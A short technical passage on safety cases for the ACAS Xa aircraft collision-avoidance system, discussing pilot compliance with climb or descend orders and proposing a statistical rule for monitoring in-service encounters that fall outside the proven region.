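For crewed aircraft, q may be too large for the worst-case proof to contribute much. Michalski and Drozdowski found that in Europe at most a third of pilots follow an order to climb or descend correctly. At that rate, at least two-thirds of encounters with such an order would leave any D that requires the standard response. Nearly all of the argument would then depend on r, and therefore on the probability model.

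Traffic also changes. EUROCONTROL's encounters represent traffic in 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks missing from those encounters. The operator can set a simple monitoring rule in advance. Suppose the safety case assumes q = 1% and the operator records 1,000 encounters a month, so about ten should leave D. If the operator investigates whenever the count reaches 20, it would have a false alarm about once in 25 years while q stays at 1%. If q doubled to 2%, the count would reach 20 in slightly more than half of months. The operator should also agree in advance what to do when the count reaches 20, such as limiting where the aircraft may fly until a new proof covers the behaviour that caused the excess.
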